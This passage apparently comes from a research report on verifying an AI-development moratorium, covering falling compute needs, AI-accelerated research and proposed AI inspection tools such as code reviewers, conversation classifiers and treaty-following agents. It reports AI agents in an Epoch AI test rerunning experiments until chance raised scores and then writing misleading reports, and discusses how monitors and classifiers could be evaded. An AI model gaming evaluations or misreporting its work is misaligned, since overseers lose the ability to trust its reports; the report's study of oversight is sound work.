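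Some agreements would suffer less from this erosion. Scher and Thiergart point out that better methods help everyone, so whoever has the most compute will probably still have the most capable models. If an agreement covered only the leading models of the day, verifiers could keep monitoring just the largest sites. A moratorium is harder to verify over time because it sets a fixed capability level that nobody may pass, and smaller and smaller sites become able to pass it. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough, but they expect that verifiers will need to monitor much more compute over time.

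### How fast the compute requirement is falling

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Most later estimates, collected in an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, are higher. A 2025 study by Ho and different colleagues found sixfold a year by its main method, and Scher guessed twentyfold that year, with a range of 2 to 200. The essay's own guess is tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though the essay says this guess might change from day to day. If research continued as before, the hundredfold reduction would take between 14 months and nearly seven years at the rates in that 80% range.

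The range is wide because the data are poor. One common method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly their training compute fell. With few models, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the training compute. This gap more likely reflects differences between the two companies, but using it to measure progress would give a fivefold gain in a month, or more than 200-million-fold in a year.

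Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once but usually assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that this assumption could make one such estimate of the rate of progress up to nine times too high. Companies also publish little about the compute they use in post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

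A direct comparison gives a lower figure. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The Epoch AI essay uses the scores of GPT models of different sizes to estimate a two- to fivefold improvement a year.

### How much of this progress depends on scale

These estimates cover a period when companies were buying more chips every year. A moratorium would end that buildup, and how much it slowed the search for better methods would depend on where the improvements came from.

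Tenfold progress a year would imply that training became a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs are fairly similar. Part of the explanation may be that some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older type of language model. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Most of the gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

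On this view, much of what looks like steady invention comes from running a few old ideas on more chips. A compute cap would then stop much of the progress, because developers could not reach the scale at which the gains appear. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 FLOP is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. It also accounts for only about 2.2-fold progress a year, well short of tenfold.

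Better training data may explain much of the rest. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and distillation can add to the gains. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A compute cap would do less to stop this kind of progress, since good data helps small training runs too.

However, distillation mostly helps a small model catch up with an existing larger one. During a moratorium, it would make existing abilities cheaper to reproduce without directly producing new ones. That would be a serious problem for an agreement meant to keep today's strongest models away from small groups, but less serious for one meant to prevent stronger models.

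The Epoch AI essay concludes that scale and data both matter but does not determine how much each contributes. It notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits the data explanation better. If that explanation is right, a moratorium would be harder to verify, because data work needs few chips.

### What happens to progress when compute stops growing

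The fullest published model of a slowdown treats compute as the driver of almost everything. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by the "time horizon". This is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. For software tasks it doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model begins with two equations:

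Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply C. E is the compute used for experiments. The parameter λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, the equations reduce to

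growth rate of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute,

where s is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in training compute, which Whitfill and colleagues estimate at about 0.45. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates in the past, they infer that s is constant too. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the time horizon.

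To test this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since the models in each family share training methods. A single value of s explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They consider this limited evidence, because it comes from only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly at the top.

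Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. AI agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

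The main assumption is that research is limited by compute and never by the number of researchers. This rules out a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the same chips. If human staff are added to the model, halving compute growth would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding large numbers of AI researchers could change the result far more.

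The forecast also concerns a slowdown, and its final equation works only while compute is still growing fast. For a complete halt it is better to return to the second equation and hold E constant. The solution is

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β),

where g is the growth rate of A at the moment compute stops growing. Algorithms keep improving, but more slowly each year. As an illustration, suppose they were improving threefold a year beforehand, so that g is ln(3), or about 1.1. If β is 1, a hundredfold improvement takes 90 years. If β is 0.5, it takes 16. The first figure would make a compute limit look almost permanent, while the second is close to the quarter-pace example, and the evidence on β is too weak to choose between them with any confidence.

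The AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI could automate its own development, also counts programmers and AI systems as inputs to research. With one set of parameters, it predicts that AI systems will be able to take over an AI company's coding in 2030 and that superintelligence will follow 1.3 years later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, AI systems reach the coding milestone in 2039, and superintelligence takes well over five more years. If compute stops growing only at the start of 2029, the coding milestone is delayed by about a year, to March 2031, and superintelligence follows four years later. The later halt causes less delay because companies would already have the chips they need.

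The 2027 case slows overall progress about fourfold, partly because training runs stop getting bigger. Software progress alone falls to roughly half its normal pace, averaged over the first twelve years. Because software progress weakens a compute threshold over time, the half-pace column in the table fits this case better. It gives 8.4 years for the hundredfold reduction if the normal rate is threefold a year, and four years if it is tenfold.

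Both models describe a world in which all chips keep running and research is unrestricted. A moratorium would switch off many chips and ban the most relevant research, so progress could be slower than either model predicts. For example, the AI Futures Model assumes that cutting experimental compute to a tenth would immediately slow algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.5.

### More efficient chips

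Better chips shrink the equipment that inspectors have to find, although a training run still takes the same number of operations. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.3-fold annual gain in computing power per dollar, in addition to the 1.6-fold gain per watt. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the electricity needed to train a model of a given capability over a given period falls by a factor of 4.8 each year. A run that needs a 1 MW cluster today would need about 10 kW after three years, roughly what nine American homes use.

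A moratorium that restricted chip design and manufacture, as the draft does, could slow this trend more easily than it could slow algorithmic progress, because new chips have to come from a few very expensive factories. Defining which chips count as AI chips is harder, and the United States has already had to revise the definition in its export controls. Scher and Thiergart warn that people might one day pool gaming processors for training, as they have for mining cryptocurrency. They think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large pool, but monitoring consumer computers would seriously intrude on privacy.

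### AI systems that do research

The slowdown models become much less reassuring if AI systems can replace scarce researchers. The best evidence of how far this replacement has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, studied internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

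The uncertainty is considerable. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

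A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. AI assistance mostly speeds up the algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have become roughly two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become more productive by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
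3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain needed today is higher still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues. The square in the second step depends on a simple economic model, and a different balance between labour and compute would change the result substantially.

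AI agents do much worse when they work alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying earlier work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading reports. Even models that had probably seen the paper in training failed to match the human method.

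*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers and completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results.

These findings are compatible with METR's. AI systems were making skilled people much faster but could not replace them. While that remains true, inspectors can learn a good deal by tracking a few thousand researchers, although each researcher can now do more in secret. A hidden team would need little compute to repeat Epoch AI's experiment, since 16 chips provide 3,000 hours of processor time in about eight days.

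The situation may not last long. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, and newer models than the two they tested are already on sale. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Anthropic's models will be leading the company's research by mid-2027. A moratorium would presumably freeze AI at about its level on the first day, so it matters a great deal whether the moratorium begins before or after models start leading research.

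If AI researchers did become plentiful, a shortage of compute might still hold them back. Economists often describe production from two inputs with the formula

output = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here K is compute, L is the labour of AI researchers, and output is the speed of software progress. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other, so extra researchers help less and less. With α at one half and K fixed at 1, unlimited labour raises the speed of progress to at most 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. In one estimate from American manufacturing, ρ is −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about six times today's speed. Starting from the threefold rate, progress at that ceiling would bring the hundredfold reduction in about eight months. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times, and the reduction would take about seven weeks.

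Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that figures from factories overstate the compute bottleneck. More efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips, and cleverer researchers can design better experiments. Experiments close to the scale of leading models have also become scarcer over the past decade, yet progress has not slowed. Sceptics reply that the results of small experiments can be misleading.

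The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce at least a 100,000-fold gain within a year, while the more sceptical Epoch AI essay gives about 15%. Even a sixfold acceleration, the maximum in the pessimistic case, would weaken a threshold faster than diplomats could renegotiate it.

### Ageing equipment and cryptography

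Equipment that inspectors can trust at the start may also become untrustworthy later. Scher and Thiergart argue that most verification methods rely on attackers being no more capable than today's. Security researchers define the strongest of today's attackers as roughly 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, an operation very few governments can mount. If AI systems matched human experts, a government's top-priority operation might instead have the equivalent of 100,000 experts.

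Inspectors can change a camera or a seal on their next visit, but they cannot easily change a secret key inside a chip. Better-protected chips would take years to arrive, so hardware this slow to replace could be obsolete soon after it was installed. Scher and Thiergart add that cryptography might also fail, and that very advanced AI might find ways to make chips outside the existing supply chain. They think it is probably futile to design equipment now to withstand superintelligent AI.

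AI could also help defenders, for instance by finding weaknesses before an attacker does. A moratorium that worked would prevent the most extreme of these threats, because nobody would have superintelligent AI. The concern is greatest if an agreement begins after highly capable systems exist, or if a covert project gets far ahead of the inspectors.

Existing AI has found weaknesses in cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan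 to move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had previously planned.

The designs for verifying data centres depend on cryptography to prevent undetected changes to records and to sign messages from chips. The statement does not establish whether the weaknesses affect the functions these designs would use, but it does show that a long agreement would need a way to replace its cryptography. Cankaya's design favours devices with fixed circuits because both sides can inspect them, but cryptography is harder to replace in these devices than in software.

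### Limiting capability instead of compute

A limit on what a model can do would not weaken as methods improved, because it would apply however little compute went into the model. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something of this kind on 30 November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would rise over time, so this is a plan for pacing AI and not a moratorium, but a moratorium could use the same measure.

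The yardstick they suggested came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower values mean better prediction. Inspectors could calculate it cheaply from any agreed set of texts, and could do so while training was still going on.

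Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This training can make a model much better at research or programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

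Tests of practical skill would be closer to what governments care about. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's evaluations of public models that the skills that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Experts can also disagree about the same model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If a company and an evaluator with unusually good access can disagree on this, two rival governments probably would too.

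A capability limit also requires inspectors to have a model to test. They could test declared models, which would catch improvements that a compute limit had missed. To test a covert model, they would first have to find the chips or the people involved, which gets harder as compute requirements fall.

### From a long moratorium to AI tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want a ban on frontier AI development, do not think any monitoring system could last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient AI methods, perhaps by studying existing language models, or that a rogue actor would evade the ban. They think a permanent ban would probably require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities, and they would oppose one anyway. They see a moratorium as a way to gain time, possibly several decades,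 in which biotechnology could make human researchers intelligent enough to build superintelligence safely.

They offer an argument without numbers, but the illustrative rates support the same conclusion. After 20 years at half the threefold pace, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.7 × 10^19, or 18 minutes on 16 chips at the rate Scher and colleagues use. At a quarter of the pace, it would take three days. Extrapolations this long are unreliable, and training must require some minimum amount of compute. Still, if progress continued at close to these rates, no limit on compute would hold for 20 years unless governments lowered it repeatedly.

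Each reduction would give inspectors more to examine. By the estimates Koopmanschap and Barten cite, lowering the size of interest from 10 MW to 0.1 MW increases the number of data centres to inspect more than twentyfold. Inspectors would also have to read permitted work at declared sites more closely, because small experiments and conversations with AI models would start to matter. A rack that generates 100,000 tokens a second produces 8.6 billion a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens, so reading all of that rack's output would take about 54,000 people.

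This argument for using AI tools to review code, records and model output holds only if research keeps advancing despite the ban, fast enough that the limits have to be lowered while the moratorium is still needed, and if governments want a large amount of permitted computing to continue. If they switched off most AI chips, there would be far less output to review, and inspectors could do much of the checking with power meters.

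The violations must also be too rare for random sampling to detect. A dozen or so people could read 3,000 sampled replies of 500 words each in a day, which would be enough to detect a violation that occurs once per thousand replies. But they would almost certainly miss a single conversation in which a model worked out a better training method.

Finally, the tools have to be good enough, and their makers could build them only from models that the agreement allows. Those models would have learned from research done before the moratorium, but inspectors would increasingly need them to recognise methods invented later.

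## Design proposals for narrow AI tools that verify compliance

Most published designs for AI inspectors are only a paragraph or two long. Scher and Thiergart surveyed the subject in November 2024 and called it under-explored. They thought such tools might be especially effective, because an AI system could read secret material and report only a conclusion. A human inspector who reads a rival's code will remember some of it. An AI system can also review far more material than a team of people.

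The table lists the main proposals. Most are for tools that would examine evidence for inspectors. Treaty-following agents would instead do ordinary work for a government or company but refuse instructions that would break the agreement.

| Tool | Input | Task | Output | Nearest existing counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | Code, experiment logs, research documents | Spot restricted research | Compliant, or the reason for concern | Commercial AI code reviewers |
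| Inference classifier | Requests to a model, its use of tools, its answers | Spot prohibited uses | "Permitted" or "not permitted" | AI companies' misuse filters |
| Video and sensor analyser | Camera footage, power and memory readings | Spot unusual activity | Events for inspectors to check | Detectors of unauthorised cryptocurrency mining |
| Confidential verifier | Secret code, data or models | Answer an agreed question | An agreed form of answer, such as yes or no | A 2026 research prototype |
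| Lie detector | Interviews | Judge whether someone is lying | A reason to ask more questions | The polygraph |
| Treaty-following agent | An instruction and a treaty text | Judge whether an action is allowed | Action or refusal | Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests |

### Reviewing code and experiment logs

Scher proposes that an AI system screen all research and production code at high-risk organisations, such as former frontier developers. It could also screen experiment logs and research documents. The system would give human inspectors only its findings about compliance, for example that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm, and inspectors would look at the material itself only when necessary. Scher suggests automating the review of research plans and of papers awaiting publication in a similar way.

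The AI code reviewers already on sale look mainly for bugs and security flaws, so someone would have to teach them what an agreement prohibits.

The biggest gap in the design is the lack of tests for telling permitted work from restricted work. Scher deliberately leaves open which research to ban. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes ways to check models, data and code, but assumes the parties already have a set of tests to apply. Nobody appears to have published a collection of permitted and restricted code that developers could use to build an AI code reviewer or measure how well it works.

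### One code change, from submission to inspection

Suppose that a company used to train frontier models and now only runs existing ones. One of its engineers finds a way to do a central calculation with less memory traffic, as the inventors of FlashAttention did. No published proposal follows such a change all the way through, but Scher's code reviewer could be combined with parts of other designs as follows:

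1. The engineer submits the change, and the company records its hash in a signed ledger. This fixes the version under review.
2. The company passes the change to the AI reviewer in a secured environment, along with the surrounding code, the experiment logs and the registered research plan.
3. The reviewer compares the change with the agreement's definition of restricted research and its list of approved methods.
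4. The reviewer releases one of three findings: compliant, flagged under a particular rule, or undecided.
5. If the change is compliant, inspectors receive only the finding and the hash, and the company can use the code.
6. Otherwise, human inspectors examine the change itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a multinational committee, using computers with no outside connection, examine suspicious AI conversations. The same committee could examine code.
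7. The inspectors question the engineer and then accept the change, limit its use or report a possible breach.
8. When the company runs the code, inspectors check that its hash matches the reviewed version.

This change would be hard to classify because it would make existing models cheaper to run, which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows, but might also make new models cheaper to train, which the draft is meant to prevent. The inspectors could accept it for inference and leave it off the list of approved techniques. Under the draft, nobody could then use it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP. But the engineer would still know the method, and the review could not stop anyone from using it on hidden chips.

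The number of inspectors needed would depend mostly on how often the reviewer flagged a change. If 1,000 engineers each submitted five changes a day and the reviewer flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 50 changes to examine each day. At two hours per change, that would occupy about 13 inspectors at a single company.

### Classifiers for AI conversations

Scher and Thiergart describe an inference classifier in more detail than any of the other tools. One country would build the classifier, and the other would run it in its own data centres on all the inputs and outputs of its models. The host country could confirm that the classifier sent back only a word or two, and so could not carry secrets abroad. The builder would keep the classifier's workings hidden from the host, which would make it harder to evade. They expect the classifier to add less than 10% to the cost of running the models.

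They also argue that a classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because a serious project would need to question a model many times. By the same calculation as for sampled records, a classifier that caught only 1% of prohibited requests would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. This assumes that misses are independent. In practice, a classifier that misses one request will probably miss similar ones, so the real chance could be much lower.

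False alarms are a bigger practical problem. A rack that produces 8.6 billion tokens a day could write about 13 million replies of 500 words each. If the classifier wrongly flagged one reply in a thousand, 54 people would have to spend all day reading flagged replies. For one person to keep up, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one reply in 54,000.

The wording of a rule affects how well a classifier can apply it. Scher and Thiergart note that a ban on all conversations about cybersecurity would be easier to apply than a ban on those that support cyberattacks, because the classifier would have to identify only a conversation's topic, not its purpose. Similarly, a classifier could more easily block every conversation about training methods than only those that support banned AI research, but the broader rule would also obstruct people building permitted medical systems.

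Inspectors would also need evidence that every conversation passed through the classifier. One option is to keep a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre whose chips process only requests that the classifier has checked. Another is to rerun a sample of conversations and compare the classifier's results with those the host declared.

### Cameras, sensors and supply chains

Reviewing camera footage is one of the simplest uses for AI because a tool can be built to recognise that someone has moved a server without any training in AI research. A thousand cameras running day and night produce 24,000 hours of footage a day, which 3,000 people would each need eight hours to watch at normal speed. Scher and Thiergart propose that a trusted model search the footage for possible violations. They also suggest that drones from several countries follow chipmaking machines and finished chips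 in transit.

Sensor readings are harder to interpret. Scher suggests classifying jobs by their power draw, their memory use and the organisation running them. Cloud companies already offer tools for a similar problem, detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Classifying jobs this way might work for a rule that banned all new training, since training and inference differ physically. Scher expects most realistic rules to be harder to enforce this way, because a permitted experiment and a prohibited one could produce much the same sensor readings.

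### A verifier that releases only an agreed answer

The closest published design for examining secrets comes from researchers at Google, though it was not written for treaties. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as a neutral third party. The two sides agree in advance on the model, the exact question, what it may read and what it may answer. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database, and can answer only "YES" or "NO". In another, a landlord and a business tenant let a model review the day's camera recordings, and it alerts them both only if it finds serious damage.

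The design requires that the model retain nothing between uses, that information enter and leave only by agreed routes that both sides can check, and that the model be capable and trustworthy enough for the task. In January 2025 Shumailov and colleagues considered all three only partly achievable. For example, the secure modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not ensure that a model retained nothing, so operators might have to switch the chips off and on between uses. As a thought experiment, they described building an open model permanently into a chip, comparing an X-ray of the chip with its blueprints, and placing the chip in an enclosure that blocks radio signals. Cankaya's doubts about whether rivals could ever vet a complicated chip would apply to this one too.

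Restricting the answer puts a limit on how much it can reveal. If there are N possible answers, each one carries at most log2(N) bits of information:

- A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit.
- A choice among 16 agreed findings carries at most 4 bits.
- A free-text answer of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry up to 332 bits.

With one yes-or-no answer for each of 5,000 code changes a day, the answers could reveal at most 5,000 bits a day, or about 100 words of plain text. This limit covers only the answers, and Shumailov and colleagues warn that secure equipment can also leak information through its timing, power use or electromagnetic signals. A short answer is also harder to act on, because "YES" does not identify the line of code an inspector should look at.

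Duddu and He have since built a prototype based on a similar idea, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). They ran language models inside trusted execution environments, the protected parts of processors described earlier. They trained the models not to repeat sensitive inputs and added a second component that checks each answer and rewrites it if it seems to reveal too much. Users receive signed evidence of what the system did with their data. The prototype answered questions about a private document, found what several parties' private lists had in common, and searched a private database. The changes lowered the models' performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points.

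The prototype shows that engineers can build such a system from current technology, but its security assumptions suit companies better than rival states. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, and they exclude attacks based on timing or power use. They did not test the system on treaty compliance. The system also answers in free text, so it relies on the second component to catch leaks that a fixed list of answers would limit automatically. The jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose might suit two governments better as a place to run a verifier, but nobody has built one.

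Scher and Thiergart suggest a more active version called an "Evaluations Bot". Testing a secret model properly can require access to its weights and many rounds of experiments, and a government would hesitate to let a rival's staff do this. Two countries could instead build an AI tester together, so that each could check that it was competent and had no hidden instructions to leak information. It would work inside a data centre that both trusted and release only the results. Scher and Thiergart do not explain how the governments would check for hidden instructions, which is probably the hardest part.

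### Lie detection for interviews

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how arms control for software with human-level intelligence would differ from arms control for nuclear weapons. In both cases, inspectors would want to know whether people were telling the truth. Scher proposes that governments sponsor research into better lie detection and use it when interviewing high-risk researchers and officials likely to know about covert projects.

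The proposal does not specify what an AI lie detector would measure, and nobody appears to have published a design for one to be used in treaty interviews. Even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag honest people, because so few of those interviewed would be hiding anything. Suppose inspectors interview 5,000 researchers, of whom ten are lying about a covert project. A detector that caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people would flag eight liars and 499 honest people, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would be lying. This supports Scher's view that a weak signal should prompt only further investigation.

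In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman argued that AI could become more transparent than humans, allowing people to verify to one another how a system works. He also cautioned that users might doubt ChatGPT's advice if it recommended a regulation that favoured the company that made it. A government would have the same doubt about a verifier that its rival had built.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

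*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal study, proposes AI agents that generally obey their users but refuse actions that would breach a particular treaty. It builds on earlier proposals for agents that obey domestic law. Under a moratorium, such an agent might improve a hospital's software but refuse to design a better method for training language models.

The study describes one way for an agent to decide:

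1. It identifies any part of the treaty that its goal or plan might breach.
2. It works through the plausible interpretations of that part.
3. If the meaning is still unclear, it consults other sources, such as rulings by a tribunal set up under the treaty.
4. It estimates the likelihood of a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk that the treaty accepts.
5. It carries out the plan, or refuses and looks for an alternative.

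Doing this before every action would be expensive, so agents might reuse earlier decisions or consult a specialised legal agent.

The idea is attractive partly because AI agents could otherwise make violations easier to hide. The study points out that an agent loyal to its government and indifferent to the law would be less likely than a human employee to object, resign or tell a journalist. Replacing researchers with such agents would remove many of the whistleblowers that other verification methods depend on.

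In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered a similar idea, in which countries would agree to train their models to follow international agreements. They worried that this would be harder to train than a fixed rule, such as refusing to help make biological weapons, because treaties change. *Treaty-Following AI* partly avoids this problem by having the agent read the treaty as it works, so a government could update the text without retraining the agent. But each side would then need evidence that the other's agents were still using the agreed text. The paper acknowledges both this problem and the possibility that an agent's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached a decision.

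A government that wanted to break the agreement could also use an agent without these restrictions. Scher and Thiergart thought that checking for this would probably require rerunning parts of a model's training and confirming that the same model was in use afterwards. Treaty-following agents could therefore reduce violations, including accidental ones, at declared sites, but would provide little evidence about covert projects.

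### The 2024 estimates and progress since

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long several of these tools would take to develop and rated the feasibility of each as medium. The table compares their estimates with what exists two years later.

| Tool | Estimate in November 2024 | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference classifiers | 1–2 years | Companies filter their own services; no published version in which one state checks another |
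| Proof that classifiers check every conversation | 1–4 years | Laboratory methods for rerunning AI work, but no complete system |
| AI that studies secrets and releases a safe result | 1–4 years | Duddu and He's prototype, not tested on treaties |
| Activity logs of AI systems that help design chips or algorithms, open to a trusted verifier | 1–5 years | Companies keep internal records; no published shared system |
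| Models that will not help break treaties | "1–100?" years | Published proposals, but no demonstrated system |

The estimates were rough and depended on a serious effort, so they don't count as failed predictions. Content filters were already common in 2024, but proving to foreign inspectors that a filter covers everything is still a major obstacle. The range for treaty-following models is wide because it covers two problems. Scher and Thiergart thought a few years of substantial research could make 2024 models resist attempts to talk them out of their rules. For much more advanced systems, they thought the problem might be as hard as aligning AI with human intentions in general.

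### What makes a tool narrow

The verifier that Shumailov and colleagues describe is narrow only because of the restrictions around it. They suggest using a general language model, such as Google's Gemma, which could do many other things if someone copied it out of the secure environment. A camera tool that recognises server racks has no other abilities.

Even the restricted task of reviewing AI research may require broad knowledge. To recognise that unfamiliar code would make training more efficient, a reviewer has to understand how training works and why the change might help. Inventing the method takes much of the same knowledge. Scher wants AI reviewers to be good at the relevant skills, but also suggests preventing chips from running models capable of restricted research. If the best reviewers can do such research, an agreement would need an exception for the inspectors' tools.

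The overlap is probably incomplete. Recognising a good idea is often easier than having one, and the models that failed to invent a new training method in Epoch AI's test could still write and run the experiments. Checking whether code uses only methods from an approved list also requires less insight than judging whether an unfamiliar method would advance AI. An agreement that relied on such a list could use a less capable reviewer, but that reviewer would have to send more harmless new ideas to human inspectors.

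General models could also help write narrower tools. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, to check solutions to small mathematical puzzles, it did badly, but it more often wrote a correct program to do the checking. Inspectors might similarly use a general model to write a program with fixed rules for detecting known methods. Both governments could read the program line by line, which they cannot do with a language model. The program would not detect methods that its rules did not cover.

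### How a moratorium could supply its own tools

Freezing existing models and using them for inspections would require the fewest exceptions. The draft agreement does not count prompting as a method of creating frontier models, because prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged. Inspectors could therefore keep a frozen model partly up to date by giving it new documents to read. However, its underlying abilities would stay the same while human researchers continued to learn, and anyone trying to evade it would have years to study it. Shumailov and colleagues note that models with public weights are easier to verify but also easier for attackers to study in advance. Making the weights public would conflict with Scher and Thiergart's proposal to keep a classifier's workings hidden, and no published design provides both easy verification and secrecy.

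Inspectors could also retrain an existing model for the task. The draft counts fine-tuning as a training run, so the post-training limits would apply. A common approximation for the compute needed is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP would allow about 24 billion tokens of further training without permission. That is far more than developers usually need to teach a model one classification task. Compute limits would therefore not prevent inspectors from adapting an existing model, though existing models might not be capable enough for the task.

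Small specialised models would also fit within the limits. Training a model with one billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 6% of the approval threshold. Such models should suit camera footage and sensor readings, where the categories are simple and examples are easy to produce. A small model for reviewing code would interpret it less well than a larger one, and its developers would need many examples of restricted research to train it. Gathering those examples would create the kind of collection that Scher wants to keep from spreading.

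If neither approach worked well enough, the agreement could license the development of a more capable verifier. This would weaken the moratorium most, since a model better at judging AI research would probably also be better at doing it. The draft's examples of possible exceptions, medical systems and self-driving vehicles, do not raise this problem so directly. Inspectors would have to supervise the training, protect the weights from theft and make sure nobody used the model for research. States could avoid needing a licence at first by building their tools before the agreement took effect, but they would face the same choice when those tools became outdated. Under the draft, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block a new verifier if it suspected the other wanted the model for something else.

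## Experiments on the reliability and discretion of AI reviewers

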